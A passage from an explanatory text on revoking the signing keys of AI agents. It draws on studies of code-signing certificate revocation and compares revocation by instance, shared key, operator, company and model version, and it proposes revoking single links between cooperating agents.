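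In an emergency, the travel company should keep its server running and publish a new list without the stolen key, rather than take the whole list offline. When a website downloads the new list and the key is missing, it must stop accepting that key. When the download fails, the website must keep the keys it has stored, because otherwise a brief fault at the travel company would lock its agents out everywhere. A thief who can knock the company's server offline may therefore be able to keep the stolen key working for longer.

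### How revocation failed in code signing

Software publishers have dealt with stolen keys for much longer than agent operators have. For *The Broken Shield*, Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2018) checked the revocation lists for Windows code-signing certificates daily from April to September 2017. They saw 2,617 certificates added and could match 254 to known malware.

The authorities revoked these certificates an average of 171.4 days after antivirus software first detected the malware. The median was 38 days, but a few very long delays, up to 1,553 days, raised the average. The industry's rules gave authorities seven days to revoke a certificate after a report of abuse, unless its owner had a good reason for delay. If Windows couldn't check whether a certificate was still valid, it usually let the program run without a warning.

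Even when revocation worked as designed, it often left older malware trusted. Timestamped signatures outlast the certificate, so an authority that revokes a certificate must also choose the date from which its signatures become invalid. If a thief starts signing malware on 1 March and the authority sets that date at 1 April, Windows will reject anything signed in April but still trust the malware signed in March.

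Kotzias, Matic and colleagues (2015) proposed "hard" revocation, in which the authority sets the revocation date to the certificate's first day. This invalidates every program ever signed with the certificate. The drawback is that these include the honest publisher's programs. Kim and colleagues found that authorities had chosen a later date for 891 revoked certificates in one of their samples. For 45 of these, the date was too late, which left 250 malicious files valid. Their paper's summary gives higher figures of 62 certificates and 402 files.

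More recent evidence from Zhao and colleagues is mixed. Authorities now publish reasons for revocation more often, and they used hard revocation for 941 of 1,354 revoked certificates linked to timestamped malware or unwanted programs. But 322 of the 1,354, nearly a quarter, still had a revocation date that was too late. Authorities had revoked 17.56% of malware-signing certificates, compared with about 24% in a smaller 2017 study, though the samples are too different to prove a decline.

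Zhao and colleagues also identified "ghost certificates", which nobody can revoke. Windows accepts a revocation only if the authority signs it with the same intermediate certificate that it used to issue the abused certificate. Once the intermediate certificate expires, the authority may have to destroy its key, and can then no longer sign a revocation that Windows will accept. Of 9,725 abused certificates that authorities had not revoked, 3,789 met the conditions for becoming ghost certificates.

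Signed web requests mostly avoid the problem of old signatures, because a hotel checks each request on arrival and can reject one that has expired. The problem remains for credentials that last for months, such as a company's mandate to its agent, and for disputes that reach court. A thief with the travel company's key can put any date in a signature, including one before the theft, so the parties would need an independent timestamp to show when the signature was made.

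### One key for everyone, or one for each instance

If the travel company signs every request with one key, deleting that key stops all thousand copies of its assistant, even though only one is ordering forty rooms. The company may therefore hesitate to delete it while it investigates, so sharing a key among too many copies can also delay revocation.

A separate key for each instance solves that problem if the operator is honest. The company can stop the faulty copy within seconds of finding it, without affecting the other 999 customers. A dishonest operator can create a new instance with a new key just as quickly, and the hotel will have no record of it.

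| What the hotel blocks | Who else loses access | How a dishonest operator could return |
|---|---|---|
| One instance | Nobody | Start another instance |
| One key shared by an agent's customers | All the agent's customers | Publish another key |
| The operator's web address | Customers of every agent that signs from that address | Set up another address, which Web Bot Auth does not try to prevent |
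| The operator's verified company name | Customers of all its agents, at any address | Set up another company, or steal a company's identity |
| One model version | Customers of every operator that uses it | Switch to another model |

Abusers of code-signing certificates already use multiple certificates to get round revocation. Zhao and colleagues linked 13,747 of 23,252 abused certificates to groups, each held by a single entity. The largest group had 784 certificates under 337 names, and authorities had revoked fewer than 1% of those certificates. The study also found 315 cases in which malware used multiple certificates to get round revocation.

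Chan, Kolt and colleagues suggest an identifier with one part for the system and another for the instance, which would allow a compromise. The operator's name could go alongside it. The hotel would first block the instance and send the operator a complaint. If the operator fixed the fault, its other customers would notice nothing. If the same behaviour came back under a new instance number, or the operator didn't reply, the hotel would block the operator. The hotel could also limit the total number of rooms that the operator's instances book in an hour, so that a new instance number would not allow extra bookings.

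The scope of a revocation is harder to get right when agents share helpers. Suppose the Lisbon traveller's assistant and a business customer's assistant both use the hotel-search agent finder-3. If the traveller withdraws permission, finder-3 should lose its authority to search for that person but keep working for the business customer. *VERA* (2026) proposes revoking only the link between two agents, instead of a whole credential or everything below it. An agent with another valid source of authority stays active.

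Under this rule, the system has to consider simultaneous revocations together. If the traveller and the business customer withdraw permission at the same moment and the system checks each withdrawal separately, it will find each time that finder-3 still has the other customer's authority, even though neither customer still permits it to act.
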